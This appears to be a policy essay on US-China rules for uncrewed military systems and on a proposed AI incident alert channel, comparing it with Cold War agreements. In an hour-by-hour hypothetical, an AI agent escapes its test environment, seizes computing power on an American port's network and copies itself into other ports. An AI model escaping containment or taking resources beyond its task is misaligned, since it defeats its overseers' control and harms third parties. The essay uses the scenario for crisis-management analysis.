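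### Where the texts leave out uncrewed systems

The 1972 agreement defines "aircraft" as military manned craft, so it did not cover the Reaper that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023. Its definition of a warship also requires a crew. Under the US-China air annex, aircrews should avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures, a provision with little relevance to drones. Even the general rules for preventing collisions at sea require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and lawyers have to decide whether a camera and a microphone meet this requirement.

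In December 2016, with no rule to govern the encounter, Chinese sailors took an underwater drone from the water off the Philippines as an American survey ship was about to recover it. China said it had acted to protect passing ships, and returned the drone five days later. The incident became an awkward dispute over property, though taking a crewed boat would have been a grave act. The quick return suggests that governments can improvise a settlement, at least when the machine is slow, unarmed and not very secret.

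Older agreements are even less suited to AI agents on computer networks. The 1971 agreement covers nuclear weapons and the systems that warn of them. The 2013 cyber arrangement could cover an intrusion by an AI agent, since it does not depend on who or what carried out the attack, but it applies only between the United States and Russia.

A little-known 1989 agreement between the American and Soviet militaries comes close to providing rules for AI-enabled intrusions. Each side promised not to use lasers in ways that could hurt the other's personnel or damage its equipment, and not to interfere harmfully with its command networks. They also agreed on how to treat forces that entered the other's territory by mistake. Software that enters a command network by mistake resembles a lost patrol in some ways, but soldiers can explain how they got there and software may not be able to.

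### Proposed rules for autonomous systems

In a 2021 CNAS report on AI and stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Militaries would agree in advance on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave around other forces, and would have a way to discuss incidents afterwards. Horowitz and Scharre also considered marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of some areas.

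A navy would have to decide how much to reveal about the rules its autonomous boats follow. If a rival knows that a boat will fire when another vessel comes within 500 metres, the rival can keep its ships 600 metres away and avoid an accident. But it can also send a fishing boat to 510 metres every day to block the autonomous boat's path. Publishing what the boat will not do, such as fire first, reveals less and still reassures crews that meet it.

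Under one of the rules in CNAS's 2024 paper on American and Chinese forces, operators would listen on shared radio frequencies so that a crew that meets a drone can reach a person responsible for it. This would help most with remotely piloted craft, because an autonomous craft that has lost its link may have nobody listening.

Another rule would forbid blinding a system's sensors. A blinded uncrewed vessel may hit something or respond in a way its designers never tested, though the danger is less obvious than that of dazzling a human pilot. A navy that accepted this rule would give up a useful tool, because blinding a surveillance drone is one of the mildest ways to stop its surveillance.

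CNAS also wants operators to give notice when a system is out of control. Sailors and pilots already have signals for this. A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, and a drone that has lost its control link can broadcast the transponder code 7400. Such a signal is easy to send, and nearby crews can keep their distance without first deciding whether to believe it. It works less well for a drone on a secret mission, because its operators may prefer losing the drone to revealing its location.

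### What an observer can check

A crew that meets an uncrewed boat can measure its position, speed and course, photograph the hull, note its markings and lights, and record whether anyone answers the radio. Satellites and coastal radar can confirm much of this later, so a navy can prove that a boat passed too close or showed no lights.

It is hard to tell whether a person was steering a boat, because autonomy is mostly software and does not show on the hull. Radio emissions are a poor clue because an autonomous boat may transmit data constantly, while a remotely piloted one may stop transmitting for a while. Inspectors could examine the software in port, but the owner could change it soon after they left. Few militaries would allow such inspections anyway, since the code might reveal how to defeat the boat.

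Governments could agree on a label for autonomous craft, such as a blue light, but nobody could check that a craft showing the light was really autonomous. An operator planning to ram another craft might switch it on to prepare an excuse, and one who wanted rivals to think that a human had chosen to be there would leave it off.

The practical answer is to write rules about conduct and apply them to every uncrewed system, however it makes decisions. Under the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, likewise, neither navy had to prove what the other's captain was thinking when he crossed a ship's bow. States would still be unable to verify a promise to limit autonomy itself, and they could enforce rules about conduct only where they can observe it, which excludes most of what an AI agent does on a computer network.

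### The US-China AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

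US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Both governments announced an agreement within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

The Chinese and American statements are very short and almost identical. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and puts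 the exchange "by" November. The difference in terms looks like branding for now, but it could matter if the governments ever disagree about scope, because an American official might argue that a simple agent is not "super intelligence".

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The channel therefore rests on a sentence in each government's statement, whereas the 1971 agreement has articles on when to send a message and what the sender must do next.

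China's statement adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. This commitment follows the eight numbered items and does not mention AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. If an autonomous drone opened fire, the memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, since a defence ministry would know much more about the drone than a civilian AI office would. The governments have not explained which channel they would use to report such an incident. If they used both, the two accounts might conflict.

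In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would notify the other about incidents involving *its own* models. China's summary does not include this detail.

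### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new American limits on chip sales. The leaders discussed AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

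The first of these promises would cover even a drone's change of course, while the second might allow a great deal of autonomous shooting as long as it stayed minor. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

It is less clear whether the AI dialogue itself met. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Bessent had said the summit would advance it, so both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. But AsiaOne's report of his comments after the summit mentions neither a separate session nor the incident channel. The channel is best treated as agreed in principle but not yet shown to work. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

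| Question | 1971 nuclear agreement | AI incident channel, from public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | At first the hotline; since 1988 mainly the risk reduction centres | Not stated |
| What triggers a message? | A possible accidental or unexplained detonation, or signs of interference with warning systems, if war could result | A "serious incident", undefined |
| Who must send it? | The side that has the information | The side whose model is involved, according to Bessent |
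| What must follow? | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless | Not stated |

Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends a more modest start through "selective sharing", in which the two sides first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. This would at least give the staff practice, but each government could still keep quiet about the incidents that matter most.

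### An AI-agent incident, hour by hour

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent on a winter weekday. At 9 a.m. in Washington (10 p.m. in Beijing), the agent gets out of its test environment and enters the network of an American port, looking for computing power to finish its task.

| Hour | Event | What the public statements leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent escapes, and nobody notices | Whether companies must tell their government about escapes |
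| 3 | The port's cranes stop | Whether this is "serious" if nobody is hurt |
| 6 | Investigators trace the activity to servers rented by a Chinese company | Whether a victim can use the channel to ask a question |
| 7 | Washington sends a question; it is 5 a.m. in Beijing | Who is awake to receive it |
| 11 | Chinese officials start telephoning companies | How soon Beijing must answer |
| 16 | The company finds the agent and stops it | Whether it must keep the records |
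| 18 | Beijing replies that a test malfunctioned | What evidence must come with the reply |
| 24 | American officials decide how to respond | Whether they should wait, and for how long |

Bessent's description makes the government whose model is involved responsible for sending a warning, but that government may be the last to find out. In this timetable it has nothing to report for the first six hours, and even that is optimistic. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's models were responsible for its breach five days after announcing it, even though both companies were American. A channel used only for warnings would have gone unused for most of that time, so governments also have to be able to use it to ask questions.

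What happens at hour 7 depends on staffing. If the message goes to a desk in a finance or foreign ministry, it may wait until morning, and the officer who reads it may not know which company to call. A duty officer with emergency contacts for every large developer could save several hours. China's government could probably reach its companies quickly. If the roles were reversed, an American officer might find it harder, because the US government cannot pass on what a laboratory has not told it.

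By hour 11 the American side would want to know how to stop the agent more than who was to blame. The most useful reply would list the accounts and addresses the agent used, the passwords it took and the other networks it entered, because the port's engineers could act on that immediately. The engineers should keep blocking the agent while they wait for the reply.

### A false report of a malfunction

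Now suppose the attack was deliberate, and at hour 8 Beijing replies, "It malfunctioned, and we are stopping it." American officials hold back while they wait for it to stop, and the agent spends the next ten hours copying itself into other ports. The channel has helped the attacker, because the damage is much worse by the time the officials lose patience.

Refusing to believe such messages doesn't solve the problem either, because an innocent government then gains nothing by telling the truth. A guilty government can send the same denial just as easily, so a denial alone gives the victim no evidence. If American officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody ordered the attack, they will still think so after a bare denial. That is above the 75 per cent at which striking back became worthwhile in the earlier example, so they would still have reason to retaliate.

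Evidence could change this. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an innocent government can supply convincing records 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one can forge them 10 per cent of the time. Of 100 such incidents, the government ordered 80. It produces convincing records in eight of those cases and in 12 of the other 20. When the 
victim receives such records, the chance that the incident was ordered falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and the victim holds back. Without them, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

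The best evidence that an AI agent's intrusion was accidental is information that a deliberate attacker would be unwilling to reveal. An attacker can edit a transcript, but if it gave the victim a full list of the networks its agent had entered, it would lose access to all of them. The victim can also check the list against its own logs. An innocent government loses little by sharing the list, unless the agent also strayed into networks that the government was spying on.

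The United States and China have each given explanations that may have been largely true but lacked convincing evidence and did not prevent a crisis. Washington said that it had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map, and it paid compensation, but many people in China still believe the attack was deliberate. In 2023 China said that its balloon was a civilian craft that the wind had blown off course. American officials rejected the explanation and called the balloon a spying device, though they later said that it had collected no intelligence over the United States and that winds might have carried it there.

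The Shenzhen understanding might make it harder for a government to blame a machine for a major military operation. If both leaders have promised that a human will take part in any such operation, a government that blames a machine admits that it broke that promise. This would not help in the port case, because the agent belonged to a private company and nobody called the incident a military operation.

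### Whether the rules would hold in a crisis

Sceptics point out that rules of encounter work best between governments that already want to avoid trouble. In a crisis, one side may want to frighten the other, and a near-collision is an effective way to do that. The mock attacks on the *Donald Cook* were probably meant to frighten, so clearer wording would not have prevented them. CNAS's rules would have the same problem.

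Some agreements have kept working when relations were bad. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, more than 150 Soviet and American naval vessels were in the Mediterranean, and the Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was then 17 months old, and no collision started a fight, though it is impossible to say how much the rules contributed. In November 2024, when relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cold War, Russia used its risk reduction centre to give the United States half an hour's notice before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

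Russia had a selfish reason to send that notice, because it did not want the Americans to mistake the missile for a nuclear attack. The same motive should make an AI channel fairly reliable in the most dangerous cases, such as a stray agent in a nuclear command network. A government that had lost control of an agent there would badly want the other side to know the intrusion was an accident. It would have much less reason to report an espionage agent that had broken something by mistake, which is probably more common.

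### Talks as a reward

The other main objection is that China in particular may treat talks as a favour it can withdraw, and so close an incident channel with the United States when both countries need it most. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues, including the regular meetings on safety at sea. They resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

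Beijing argues that safety rules mostly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, which they do far more than Chinese forces operate near America's. Chinese officials have reportedly compared such rules to giving seat belts to people who like to speed. The argument is much weaker for AI, because both countries have companies whose agents could escape, and both have ports and power grids that could be damaged. In an article that ThePrint carried before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said both sides were "motivated" to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

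Washington is not a perfectly steady partner either. The United States let the Geneva talks lapse, and after the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the country lose its lead. A quarrel over tariffs could also easily spread to the channel, because a treasury secretary negotiated it alongside a trade truce then due to expire on 10 January 2027. The early signs are fairly good, though, since Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions.

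James Andrew Lewis, an experienced negotiator quoted in China Daily, thinks that arms control is the wrong model for now and that standards and guidelines are more realistic. An incident channel fits that advice because it does not require either side to give anything up. Leaders could assign it to technical staff who have no role in trade or Taiwan policy and who would exchange routine notices every week. Leaders could still order those staff to stop answering. With hourly test messages, like those on the 1963 hotline, the other side would at least notice the silence before the cranes stopped.
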